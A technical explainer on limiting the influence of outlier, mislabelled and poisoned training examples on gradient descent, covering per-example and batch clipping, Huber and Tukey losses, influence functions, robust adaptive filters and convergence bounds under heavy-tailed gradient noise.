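# Limiting the influence of outlier and adversarial training examples on gradient updates

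## How one example moves a model and how that can be limited

A machine-learning model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts them in many small steps. Each training example contributes to some of these steps, usually very little. Occasionally, because of a typing error, chance or deliberate tampering, one example contributes enough to change the model in a way that no other example supports. Engineers and statisticians can limit this influence by clipping the example's contribution, giving it less weight, dropping it, changing the measure of error, or replacing the ordinary average of contributions with one that resists extreme values.

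Much of the theory behind these methods is older than deep learning. Statisticians developed it for the stationary signal model, in which an observer repeatedly measures a fixed unknown quantity with noise whose distribution never changes. An example is a thermometer that occasionally gives an absurd reading in a room at constant temperature. Training data fits these assumptions less well because the parameters change at every step, so the same example contributes a different gradient each time it is used. It is therefore unclear which of the old guarantees still hold.

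### Loss, gradient and step

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits an example. For a model that predicts house prices, it could be half the squared difference between the predicted and actual prices. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small move in the opposite direction lowers the loss. The per-example gradient, g, is this list computed for one training example. It determines the direction and size of the parameter change that the example contributes at the current parameters. The norm ‖g‖ is the length of g, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

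Computing the gradient of every example before every step would cost too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a random batch of n examples and takes the step

θ_new = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n,

where the learning rate η sets the scale of the step and the average on the right is the batch gradient. Nothing in a plain average limits what one member can do to it. If g₁ becomes a thousand times longer, so does its contribution.

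### Clipping a batch and clipping an example

Clipping puts a ceiling on length. With a clipping threshold C, the rule is

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

A gradient no longer than C passes through unchanged, and a longer one shrinks to length C but keeps its direction. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares the rule to a fuse and calls it almost standard in training large language models. (A fuse cuts the current off, though, whereas clipping still lets C through.)

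Mikolov proposed gradient clipping in his 2012 doctoral thesis, where he capped each entry of the gradient separately. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) capped the gradient's norm instead. They were addressing a problem with recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, so gradients can grow exponentially with the sequence's length even when no example is bad.

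Gradients can be clipped before or after they are averaged. Batch clipping averages the gradients first and then shrinks the average if it is too long. Per-example clipping shrinks each gradient that is too long and then takes the average. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) defines the two methods side by side. Their results are similar on a well-behaved batch but differ a great deal when the batch contains an outlier.

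For example, a batch for a model with two parameters might contain three examples with gradient (1, 0) and one outlier with gradient (0, 100). The mean gradient is (0.75, 25), which points almost entirely along the outlier. Batch clipping at C = 1 shortens this mean to about (0.03, 1.00). The step is small, but the outlier still determines its direction, and the three ordinary examples have lost nearly all their effect. Per-example clipping at C = 1 shortens the outlier to (0, 1) and gives a mean of (0.75, 0.25), about 18 degrees from the direction of the ordinary gradients. The result would be the same if the outlier's gradient were (0, 1,000,000).

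Batch clipping can also miss an outlier altogether. In a batch of 100, one gradient of norm 1,000 adds at most 10 to the norm of the mean, so the mean can stay below a batch threshold of 15. Something like this may explain the results of an experiment by Nobile and Grohs (2026) in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*. They trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Test accuracy was 57.96% without clipping, 58.84% with batch clipping and 64.64% with per-example clipping. Batch clipping altered only about 0.13% of the gradients at the threshold they used, and other thresholds did not help. Nobile and Grohs suggest that a small number of examples with very large gradients explains the gap.

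Per-example clipping isolates outliers much better than batch clipping, but batch clipping is the usual choice, mostly because it takes less computation. Ordinary training software computes the batch gradient directly, without forming a separate gradient for each example. In the AlexNet experiment, even an efficient method for obtaining the per-example norms raised training time from 122 to 162 minutes. The improvement was worth the extra time there, but not when Nobile and Grohs tried per-example clipping on GPT-2, a small language model. Optax, a library for gradient-based training, offers both rules, and its documentation lists limiting the effect of outlier batch elements among the uses of per-example processing.

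A compromise is to clip the mean gradient of each small group. Suppose the four gradients above are split into two pairs. The pair without the outlier has mean (1, 0) and passes unchanged. The other pair has mean (0.5, 50), which shrinks to about (0.01, 1.00). The average of the two is roughly (0.5, 0.5), and the outlier has distorted only its own pair's contribution. Nobile and Grohs clipped groups of 8 text sequences while training a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The final loss on held-out text fell by less than 0.01 at each of three learning rates, a small gain that added virtually no computing time. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) give an idealised analysis of the trade-off between limiting outliers and averaging out ordinary noise, for groups that each take their own step. For a fixed total batch, their bound on a single outlier's influence grows in proportion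 to the group size m, while the variance of each group's gradient falls in proportion to 1/m.

Choosing the clipping threshold C requires a judgement about which gradients are extreme. Pascanu and colleagues recommend looking at the average gradient norm over many updates, and found that training is not very sensitive to the exact choice. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, which tests clipping as a privacy measure, instead sets C to the smallest norm seen in an ordinary run, so that nearly every gradient shrinks. Clipping each example's gradient this much makes the gradients almost equal in length, so an example's influence on the step depends almost entirely on its gradient's direction.

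### Clipping, weighting and changing the loss

Clipping is a form of reweighting because it multiplies each gradient g by a weight between 0 and 1, w = min(1, C/‖g‖). The outlier in the four-gradient example gets a weight of 1/100. Trimming drops suspicious examples, which is the same as giving them a weight of zero. The many methods in this family differ in the information they use to set w, and that choice affects what the model learns.

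EasyPPO concerns reinforcement learning for language models, where a second network, the critic, learns to predict the average score that the model's answers to a prompt will earn. Some prompts produce wildly varying scores. Zhou and colleagues divide each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its scores, which evens out the gradients. This doesn't change the correct prediction for any prompt, because in the idealised form of the method the weight depends on the prompt and not on any particular answer. Dropping answers that ran over the length limit, by contrast, changes the critic's target from the average score among all answers to the average among finished ones. In one run that dropped unfinished answers from the training of both networks, the share of unfinished answers climbed towards 100% while the score among finished answers kept improving.

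The weight in clipping depends on the error itself, so clipping too can change the target. For linear models it is possible to say exactly how. Let the model predict x·θ for an input x with true value y, and write r = x·θ − y for the error. The loss ½r² has gradient r·x. Whatever the parameters, this is a multiple of the same vector x, a property on which *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2024) builds its treatment of such models. Its length is |r|·‖x‖, and clipping gives

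x · r · min(1, C/(|r|·‖x‖)).

*High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates* (2025) carries out this derivation line by line and identifies the result as the gradient of another loss, one that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Huber's loss, a standard tool of robust statistics, has the same shape. But here the loss becomes linear at |r| = C/‖x‖, as *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) points out, so the threshold depends on the length of each example's input. With C = 1, the threshold is an error of 0.2 for an input of length 5 and an error of 2 for an input of length 0.5.

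For a linear model, clipping each example's gradient is equivalent to giving the example less weight when it fits badly, or to using a loss that penalizes bad fits less. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) proves this for every convex loss that depends on the parameters through a single score x·θ, at any batch size, as long as the clipping is per example. The paper also constructs a classification problem in which no gradient is longer than 1, but a clipping threshold C below 1/4 is too low. Training then converges to the minimum of the wrong loss, and a fixed gap to the best model remains however many examples there are.

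The identity fails in two cases. One is batch clipping with more than one example per batch, as *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) explains. In the four-gradient batch, each ordinary example gets a weight of about 0.04 because of the other examples in the batch, but it would get a weight of 1 in a batch of four ordinary examples. A modified loss that depends only on the example itself can't produce both weights.

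The other is any model that chooses among three or more classes with a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. Here the identity fails even for per-example clipping, and the 2020 paper on private gradient descent proves that no single loss has the clipped gradients as its gradient. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.4. The loss depends only on that number, but the length of the gradient also depends on how the other 0.6 is spread among the wrong classes. For an input of length 1, the gradient's length is about 0.85 if one wrong class has all of the 0.6 and about 0.73 if two share it equally. Clipping at a threshold of 0.8 shrinks the first gradient but not the second, although the loss is the same. Modern language models and image classifiers are of this type. For them, "clipping is a robust loss" is a useful analogy, but theorems about the robust loss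 do not automatically apply to clipping.

### Where extreme gradients come from

A long gradient can have at least four causes, and its length alone does not reveal which.

Large gradients can arise by chance. Some data regularly produce extreme values, and the severe case is called heavy-tailed noise, in which the average of ‖g‖ᵖ is finite for some p between 1 and 2 but the variance may be infinite. A batch average then converges slowly, because a single draw can outweigh all the others. Milder noise can dominate too. Zhou and colleagues split the expected squared length of a critic gradient into a part due to prediction error and a part due to random variation in the scores. Training shrinks only the first part, so the prompts with the noisiest scores have the most influence late in training.

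Wrong labels can also cause large gradients. A model that has learnt to recognise cats gets a large loss, and usually a large gradient, from a cat labelled "dog". *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) tests this in a form of training that estimates gradients from changes in the loss. When a random part of the training data was mislabelled, those examples reached the clipping threshold significantly more often than the rest. With 30% of the labels wrong, test accuracy was 73.7% with clipping and 68.1% without.

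The same paper suggests that clipping also limits the influence of examples whose correct label is ambiguous. But it can also limit examples that are rare but correct, such as an unusual disease or a sentence in a minority dialect, which fit badly because the model has not learnt them yet. If the (0, 100) in the four-gradient batch is one of these, the correct gradient is the plain mean (0.75, 25), and per-example clipping gives a result that is off by 24.75. The difference between the mean of the clipped gradients and the true mean gradient is called the clipping bias.

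The last case is data poisoning, in which someone inserts or alters examples to change how the trained model behaves. Unlike random outliers and clerical errors, an attack can be adapted to the defence. The adversary may know the clipping threshold C, and clipping leaves every gradient shorter than C unchanged, so a group of moderate gradients that all point the same way can move the model further than a single very large one.

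The right target for the gradient estimate depends on why an example is an outlier. When the noise is heavy-tailed or the example is rare but correct, the target is still the mean gradient over all the data, and clipping bias is an error to keep small. Wrong labels and poisoned examples change the target to the mean over the clean data only, so the estimate should move away from the overall mean. A method that cannot distinguish these cases has to trade clipping bias on correct data against the influence of corrupted examples.

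### One step and the finished model

Theorists usually express the amount of bad data as a corruption fraction ε, the share of training examples that are wrong or that an adversary chose. Even a small fraction can affect many training steps. With random batches of 256, about 23% of batches contain at least one bad example when ε = 0.001, and about 92% do when ε = 0.01. How the bad examples arose also matters. Assuming that 1% of the data is randomly mislabelled means assuming a much weaker opponent than an adversary who inspects all the data and then picks the worst possible 1%.

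With per-example clipping, replacing one example in a batch of n changes a single step by at most 2ηC/n, which is 0.002 when η = 0.1, C = 1 and n = 100. This limit applies only to a single step, so an example that appears ten times during training can move the finished model by more than 10 × 0.002 = 0.02.

The multiplication is valid only for models in which a training step never pushes two slightly different versions of the model further apart. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* proves that clipping preserves this property for smooth convex models of the linear type described above. Neural networks have no such guarantee. A small displacement early in training changes every later gradient, including those of the clean examples, and the two versions may drift apart.

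Bad examples whose gradients point the same way are a problem even when the loss is convex. Suppose a fraction ε of the data always contributes gradients of the maximum permitted length C in one direction. Training settles where the clean examples balance this push, which happens when their mean clipped gradient has length εC/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.01 and C = 1, that is about 0.01. If the clean gradient grows by 1 for each unit of distance from the best parameters, the model ends up about 0.01 away from them. If the loss is nearly flat and the gradient grows by only 0.001 per unit, the model ends up about 10 away, although every step stays within the limit in both cases. For wrong labels, Menon and colleagues prove that there is a data set on which a clipped loss leads to a classifier no better than guessing.

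### Proofs, measurements and experiments

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but no others. Those assumptions can differ from practice. For example, the convergence theorem of Nobile and Grohs uses a threshold that rises from one example to the next within a batch and depends on the noise parameter p, but their experiments on real data suggest that a constant threshold may work better.

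Researchers can check such assumptions by recording gradients during training and testing whether their distribution has heavy tails or stays the same over time. The results describe only the network and data measured, and they do not by themselves show that clipping helps. Reports from large training runs show what happens at full scale, but few teams can afford to repeat such a run with one setting changed. As a result, it often remains unclear whether clipping or another change made at the same time was responsible for the difference.

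A controlled experiment changes one setting and can establish cause, but usually on a smaller model and with damage that the researchers injected themselves. The number of runs also matters. EasyPPO, for example, plots one run per method and task in its main comparison. When the damage is an attack, a defence that stops the attacks in the experiment may still fail against one designed to get around it.

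## Robust estimation for stationary signals

Statisticians first defined bounded influence precisely for the simple problem of estimating one fixed number from repeated readings. For example, five readings of a quantity whose true value is about 1 might be 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50. Their mean is 10.8, which is far from all of them. The mean is the value T that minimises the sum of the squared errors (x − T)², and at that minimum the errors add up to zero. Each reading therefore pulls on T in proportion to its distance from T, and the other four balance the 50 only when T is almost 10 units away from them.

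### Huber's contamination model and loss

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber described such data with a mixture of two distributions,

(1 − ε)F + εH.

Most readings come from a known distribution F, such as the normal, but a share ε comes from a distribution H about which the statistician knows little or nothing. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of a model that is only approximately valid.

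Huber replaced the squared error with a loss that grows more slowly for large errors. For an error r and a cut-off k,

ρ(r) = ½r² if |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − ½k² otherwise.

Its derivative ψ(r) is the pull that a reading exerts on the estimate. It equals r up to the cut-off and stays at k or −k beyond it. The estimate is the T at which the pulls ψ(x − T) add up to zero. With k = 0.5, the reading of 50 exerts an upward pull of 0.5, which the other four balance when T is 0.125 above their mean of 1.0. Huber's estimate is therefore 1.125, and it would be the same if the bad reading were five million.

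A very large k gives the ordinary mean, and a k close to zero gives the median. Huber proved that if F is normal with variance 1 and H is symmetric about the true value, then his estimator, with an intermediate k chosen to suit ε, has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples among all estimators that shift along with the data. For ε = 0.05 the best k is about 1.4, and the variance of an estimate from n readings is then at most about 1.26/n for any symmetric H. The variance of the mean has no upper bound, and is about 501/n if H has a variance of 10,000. On clean normal data, Huber's estimate has a variance of about 1.05/n, which is about 5% more than the mean's 1/n.

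Any symmetric H that puts all its readings beyond the cut-off does equal damage, however far beyond it they lie, because a reading's pull does not increase past that point.

### Influence and breakdown

Frank Hampel's influence function measures how much a little data at one point x changes an estimate. If T(F) is the estimate for the distribution F, and δₓ is a distribution that always gives the value x, the influence function is the limit of

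[T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

as ε shrinks to zero. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) defines it in these terms, as the derivative of the estimate with respect to contamination at x. For the mean it is simply x − T(F), which has no limit. For Huber's estimate it is ψ(x − T) divided by the average of ψ′ over the clean data. That average measures how firmly the clean readings resist when the estimate moves.

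With standard normal data and k = 1.4, the influence function of Huber's estimate never exceeds about 1.67. One per cent of bad readings can therefore shift the estimate by roughly 0.017 at most, whereas one per cent of readings at 50 would shift the mean by 0.5. The 0.017 figure is an approximation for small amounts of contamination, and *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics* (Huber, 1972) accordingly lists the influence curve among the field's heuristic tools.

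Larger amounts call for another measure. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can carry an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean it is effectively zero, since one reading is enough. No location estimator that shifts along with the data can do better than one half, a limit that *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* attributes to Donoho and Huber. The five-reading example makes the reason visible. If the readings are 1.0, 1.0, 50, 50 and 50, the two good ones can pull down with a combined force of at most 1.0 while the three bad ones can pull up with 1.5. Huber's estimate with k = 0.5 becomes 49.67. The bad readings are now the majority, and nothing in the numbers themselves marks them as wrong. (Estimates of long vectors raise further difficulties even when the bad share is small.)

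### Losses that let distant readings go

Huber's loss caps the pull of an outlier but never removes it, which is why the estimate was 1.125 and not 1.0. A redescending loss has a ψ that falls back towards zero for large errors. A well-known example is Tukey's biweight,

ψ(r) = r(1 − r²/k²)² if |r| ≤ k, and 0 otherwise.

With k = 2, an estimate that starts at the median of 1.0 gives the reading of 50 no weight and stays at 1.0. It would also stay at 1.0 if the bad reading were 60. Redescending estimators can combine a breakdown point near one half with good precision. On data from the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, they are about 20% more efficient than Huber's estimator.

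However, the loss is no longer convex, so the equation for T can have several solutions. In the five-reading example, T = 50 is also a solution, because the bad reading fits perfectly and the four good ones are too far away to have any influence. Descent from the mean of 10.8 never moves, since every reading is more than 2 away. Statisticians therefore start from another robust estimate, such as the median, which is easy to compute when T is a single number.

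### Learning one reading at a time

Engineers needed the same protection for signals that arrive continuously. An adaptive filter, such as the echo canceller in a telephone, predicts each new value d of a signal from a list of recent inputs x, using weights w. After each prediction it corrects the weights by

w ← w + μ·ψ(e)·x,

where e = d − w·x is the prediction error and μ is the step size, which plays the part of the learning rate. With ψ(e) = e this is the least-mean-squares (LMS) filter, and it is also stochastic gradient descent on the loss ½e² with a batch of one. A burst of noise in d enters e in full and moves the weights in proportion. If ψ never exceeds k, the same burst moves them by at most μ·k·‖x‖.

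*A Novel Family of Adaptive Filtering Algorithms Based on The Logarithmic Cost* (Sayin, Vanli and Kozat, 2013) analyses and simulates this situation. It assumes d = w₀·x + n, where the true weights w₀ are fixed. The noise n always contains ordinary, normally distributed noise and, with a small probability at each moment, also a burst of much larger variance. The simulation used five weights, inputs of variance 1, ordinary noise of variance 0.01 and bursts of variance 10,000, so the typical burst was a thousand times larger than the ordinary noise.

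One of their filters uses ψ(e) = αe/(1 + α|e|), a smooth function similar to Huber's ψ. It is nearly proportional to e for small errors, and its magnitude stays below 1. With bursts at 1%, 2% and 5% of readings, this bounded filter converged, while the LMS filter with the same step sizes did not.

In the 5% case, the step size was 0.0043 and a typical input had length 2.2, so a burst of 100 moved the LMS weights by about 1. Ordinary readings remove only about 0.4% of that displacement per step, or 8% in the 20 steps before the next burst, so the displacements accumulate. A burst moves the bounded filter's weights by less than 0.01. The LMS filter's long-run excess squared error (the part due to wrong weights) is about 5, according to a standard energy-balance calculation. For the bounded filter, the formula of Sayin and colleagues gives about 0.0005. That figure assumes the best α, which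 depends on the burst rate and the ordinary noise level, and a designer may know neither.

The sign filter also protects against outliers and takes less computation. It sets ψ(e) to +1 or −1, ignoring the size of the error. It withstands bursts but converges slowly without them. Its corrections stay just as large near the right weights, so the weights jitter, and it needs a small step size to reach the same final accuracy. In the burst-free comparison by Sayin and colleagues, the step size was 0.01 for the sign filter, 0.1 for LMS and 0.12 for the bounded filter. If the weights start at a squared distance of 4 from the target, the paper's formulas imply that one LMS step removes about 15% of that squared distance and one sign step removes less than 1%. This gap closes as the error shrinks. The bounded filter largely avoids the slowdown because its corrections get smaller near the target,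 and without bursts it converged about as fast as LMS.

Some filters go further and ignore suspicious readings completely. *Study of General Robust Subband Adaptive Filtering* (Yu, He et al., 2022) describes a filter that makes no update from any error above 2.576 times the estimated standard deviation. If ordinary errors are normally distributed, this discards 1% of them. The estimate of the standard deviation must also resist bursts, so the filter computes it from the median of a window of recent squared errors. *Robust Total Least Mean M-Estimate normalized subband filter Adaptive Algorithm* (2022) describes a filter that freezes its weights in the same way, and gives 5 to 9 errors as the usual window length. In a window of nine, up to four errors can be bursts and the median will still come from an ordinary reading.

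### The best ψ depends on the noise

Boris Polyak and Yakov Tsypkin, control theorists in Moscow, worked out around 1980 how to choose ψ. As Fradkov and Polyak explain in *Adaptive and Robust Control in the USSR*, the rule starts from maximum likelihood. If the noise has probability density p, the loss should be −log p(e) and ψ its derivative. Normal noise gives the LMS filter. Noise whose density falls off exponentially on both sides gives the sign filter. A density that is normal in the middle and exponential in the tails, which is the least favourable case in Huber's theorem, gives Huber's clipped error. Cauchy noise gives a redescending ψ.

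Polyak and Tsypkin (1979), in *Adaptive estimation algorithms*, proved that recursive estimates of this kind converge and studied how fast. They showed how to choose ψ, and a matrix to replace the single step size, so that the estimate is as precise in the long run as the maximum likelihood estimate. For noise that is only partly known, they derived versions with the best worst-case precision, which connects their work to Huber's. Tsypkin and Polyak (1980) published *Robust identification* in *Automatica*, an international control journal.

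Two further papers moved from regression to minimizing a general function whose gradient can only be computed with random noise, which is much closer to training a model. Polyak and Tsypkin (1980), in *Optimal pseudogradient adaptation algorithms*, showed that the fastest methods apply a nonlinear transformation to the gradient before each step, and that the noise distribution determines the form of this transformation. Polyak and Tsypkin (1980), in *Robust pseudogradient adaptation algorithms*, gave an algorithm that does not require exact knowledge of the noise distribution and proved that it is optimal for the worst case in the long run.

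Gradient clipping also transforms a noisy gradient before taking a step, and these papers derived such transformations from a theory of noise three decades before Mikolov's thesis. However, their optimality results are asymptotic: they compare methods after very many steps and don't show which is best early on, when the sign filter, for instance, is at its slowest.

### Extreme inputs

Huber's loss limits the effect of a wrong output but not of an extreme input, which statisticians call a leverage point. In linear regression, an example's contribution to the gradient has magnitude |ψ(e)|·‖x‖, where e is the residual and ψ is the derivative of the loss. Huber's loss caps |ψ(e)| at k, but the contribution can still be as large as k·‖x‖, which is unbounded unless the inputs are bounded.

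Suppose a model predicts y = θx, and four examples have x = 1 and y = 1, so the right slope θ is 1. A fifth example has x = 100 and y = 0. Least squares gives a slope of 0.0004, and Huber's loss with k = 0.5 gives 0.0002. Under Huber's loss, the four good examples together contribute at most 2 to the size of the gradient, but the fifth can contribute up to 50. The fitted slope therefore matches the fifth example almost perfectly, and a check for large errors would flag the four good examples.

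Per-example clipping solves this problem because it caps the whole gradient, not just the error. With a threshold of 0.5, the fifth example's gradient has a magnitude of at most 0.5, and the slope is 0.875. Filter designers get a similar result by dividing the update by the size of the input. In the normalised filter of Sayin and colleagues, the length of a correction is μ|e|/(‖x‖ + |e|), which is less than μ for every input x and error e. Another option is to limit the input directly. *A survey on active noise control techniques* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) lists a 2006 method that clips the reference signal, the recording of unwanted noise from which a noise-cancelling system computes its response. Researchers are still working on impulsive noise in these systems, and *Design and Analysis of Robust Adaptive Filtering* (de S. Hermont, Flores and de Lamare, 2025) proposes another robust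 filter for it.

These remedies also reduce the influence of correct examples with extreme inputs, which can be the most informative ones. For a line through the origin, a reading at x = 100 with an error of 1 in y determines the slope to within 0.01, whereas a reading with the same error at x = 1 determines it only to within 1.

### What the guarantees assume

A short calculation shows where the proofs for these filters need their assumptions. Let v = w₀ − w be the gap between the true and current weights, so that e = x·v + n. One update changes the squared gap to

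‖v‖² − 2μ·ψ(e)·(x·v) + μ²·ψ(e)²·‖x‖².

The last term is the disturbance that the step adds. A bounded ψ keeps it below μ²k²‖x‖² even if the noise has infinite variance. The middle term is the correction. The weights approach w₀ only if the correction outweighs the disturbance on average, and the assumptions serve mostly to guarantee this.

When the target is fixed, only the updates change the gap, so the step size can shrink over time to let the disturbances die out while the corrections continue. Fradkov and Polyak give the usual conditions, which are that the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the target moves, a filter with small steps lags behind it. Sayin and colleagues provide a formula for a target that drifts at random. With five inputs of variance 1, noise of variance 0.01 and a drift whose mean squared length is 0.000005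 per step, their bounded filter with α = 1 has an excess error of about 0.0005 at a step size of μ = 0.01. Cutting μ to 0.001 raises the excess error to about 0.0025. A sudden jump in the target is even harder to handle, because at first it looks like a burst. A filter that rejects large errors stops learning until its estimate of the noise level has caught up.

The noise must also be independent of the input. At the true weights w₀, the average update is proportional to the average of ψ(n)·x, which under independence equals the average of ψ(n) times the average of x. If either average is zero, the filter does not drift away from w₀ on average. But if a sensor tends to read too high whenever the input is large, the noise depends on the input and the filter settles on the wrong weights. The calculations usually also assume that each new input is independent of the current weights, which depend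 on earlier inputs.

When noise is symmetric, the average of ψ(n) is zero because clipping removes as much from the high readings as from the low ones. If instead nine readings in ten are 1 too low and the tenth is 9 too high, the noise still averages zero and the mean is right in the long run, but Huber's estimate with a cut-off of 2 settles about 0.78 too low, and more data does not help. This is the same effect as clipping bias. In regression, inputs that average zero protect the weights from it, because the average of ψ(n) is multiplied by the average input. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) extended Huber's approach to asymmetric contamination by minimising measures that combine bias with variance. The resulting estimators make the best trade-off between the two but cannot remove the bias altogether.

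A cut-off must be set relative to the size of ordinary noise, so the proofs need a noise scale that is stable and either known or easy to estimate. In the analysis by Sayin and colleagues, the best α is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the ordinary noise. With 5% bursts, it is about 2.3 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.23 for a standard deviation of 1. Bursts get through if the cut-off is too high, and the filter becomes a slow sign filter if it is too low. A running median can follow gradual changes in scale, but both the scale and the target change while a neural network trains.

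The last requirement is that most readings are clean and pull the estimate back toward the truth. When the estimate is far from the truth, every clean reading pulls it back with the full force k. The total clean pull is then (1 − ε)k, which is larger than the bad readings' pull of at most εk if ε is below one half. Near the truth, the clean readings pull only in proportion to the remaining distance, so a one-sided group of outliers still leaves a small permanent shift, such as the 0.125 in the five-reading example. With several weights, the clean inputs must also vary in every direction. If v points in a direction in which the inputs never vary, x·v is zero and no reading corrects the error. In the simulations, the inputs had equal variance in every direction, so the pull was equally strong in all directions.

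## Convergence guarantees for clipped training under heavy-tailed noise

Proofs for adaptive filters can track the distance to a fixed set of correct weights, but a neural network has no single correct setting of its parameters, so theorists use a weaker goal. Let F(θ) be the average loss over the data and ∇F(θ) the true gradient, which each batch estimates. Training succeeds in this sense when it reaches parameters where ‖∇F(θ)‖ is below a tolerance ε_tol. The loss is nearly flat there, though the point need not be a good minimum. A convergence guarantee bounds the number of examples gradient descent must process to reach such a point.

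### The assumption, and what one draw can do

The usual assumption is that the per-example gradient g equals ∇F(θ) on average and that, at every θ,

E‖g − ∇F(θ)‖ᵖ ≤ σᵖ for some p with 1 < p ≤ 2,

where E denotes the average over random draws. At p = 2 this is ordinary finite variance. A smaller p permits more extreme draws. For example, suppose the size of the noise exceeds u with probability u^(−1.5). One draw in 1,000 is then larger than 100, and one in a million is larger than 10,000. The average size is only 3, but the variance is infinite.

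If noise of this kind, with a random sign, is added to the gradient of the loss ½θ², a draw of 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ about 1,000 away from the minimum at 0. Each later step removes a tenth of the distance, so θ needs about 66 steps to get back within 1 of the minimum, even without another large draw. If the gradient is clipped at C = 10, the same draw moves θ by only 1.

*Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2019) uses the loss θ²/2 to show that unclipped gradient descent can fail. After one step with learning rate η, the new parameter is (1 − η)θ − η·noise, and its mean square includes η² times the variance of the noise. If that variance is infinite, the expected squared gradient is infinite after a single step, for any learning rate fixed in advance. This expectation is an average over many runs, so it can be infinite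 even if most runs go well, because rare runs produce extremely large gradients.

Strictly speaking, a finite training set always has a longest gradient at any given θ, as Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, point out. Its variance is therefore finite. It may still be so large that a bound based on it is useless, and in that case a bound based on a smaller p can be much better. (Researchers disagree about whether gradient noise in real training has tails this heavy.)

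### Trading variance for bias

Clipping makes the variance finite but introduces bias, and the proofs balance the two. The argument is shortest under Nobile and Grohs's slightly stronger assumption that σᵖ bounds the average of ‖g‖ᵖ itself.

Clipping at C changes only the gradients longer than C. For those, ‖g‖ is at most ‖g‖ᵖ/C^(p−1), so the clipping bias is at most

σᵖ/C^(p−1).

A clipped gradient is never longer than C, so its squared length is at most ‖g‖ᵖ·C^(2−p). The average of n independent clipped gradients therefore has a variance of at most

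σᵖ·C^(2−p)/n.

Raising C reduces the first bound and, if p is below 2, increases the second. With p = 1.5, σ = 1 and a batch of 64, the bounds are as follows.

| Clipping threshold C | Squared bias, at most | Variance, at most | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.016 | 1.016 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 256 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.254 |

The two bounds are equal at C = σ·n^(1/p), which is 16 here. At this value of C, the squared error of the clipped average is at most 2σ²·n^(−2(p−1)/p), even though a single unclipped gradient may have infinite variance.

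To get from a good gradient estimate to a convergence guarantee, the proof needs F to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let Δ be the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. For any constant learning rate η below 1/L, the average of ‖∇F‖² over T steps is then at most

2Δ/(ηT) + the average squared error of the gradient estimates.

The first term shrinks as training goes on. The second is the error in estimating a mean, which is done separately at each step for the current θ. The argument therefore applies to training as well as to stationary signals. The true gradient and the noise distribution can both change from step to step, as long as σᵖ remains a valid bound throughout. The proof requires each batch to be drawn independently of the current parameters. Random draws from a fixed training set satisfy this even when examples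 recur, but F is then the loss on that training set, so the theorem does not cover performance on new data.

Nobile and Grohs turn this argument into a training method. They clip the kth example in each batch at σ·k^(1/p), so the threshold rises through the batch, and then average. Their Theorem 3.1 bounds the expected average of ‖∇F‖², for a constant learning rate, by

2Δ/(ηT) + 8σ²·n^(−2(p−1)/p).

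The same reasoning works if every example has the threshold σ·n^(1/p), and the calculation above then gives a constant of 2 instead of 8. The rate depends on the thresholds growing with the batch size, and an example's position in the batch has no statistical meaning.

If the batch size is fixed, longer training does not reduce the second term, so the bound cannot fall below it. With σ = 1 and n = 64, this term is 0.125 at p = 2, 0.5 at p = 1.5 and 2 at p = 1.2. The bound is uninformative at p = 1.2, because the assumption on ‖g‖ᵖ already implies that ‖∇F‖² is at most 1.

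### How many examples it takes

To lower the floor, the theory enlarges the batch. The number of steps needed grows as ε_tol^(−2), as it does without noise. At each step the gradient estimate must be accurate to within about ε_tol, which takes a batch of order (σ/ε_tol)^(p/(p−1)). Multiplying the two gives a total number of examples of order

ε_tol^(−(2 + p/(p−1))).

The exponent is 4 at p = 2, 5 at p = 1.5 and 8 at p = 1.2. For example, if σ, Δ and L are all 1 and training takes 100 steps, the version of the theorem with tuned batch sizes guarantees a root-mean-square gradient of at most 0.3. This requires batches of 100 examples at p = 2, 1,000 at p = 1.5 and a million at p = 1.2, for totals of 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million examples. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of ten multiplies these totals by 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million respectively.

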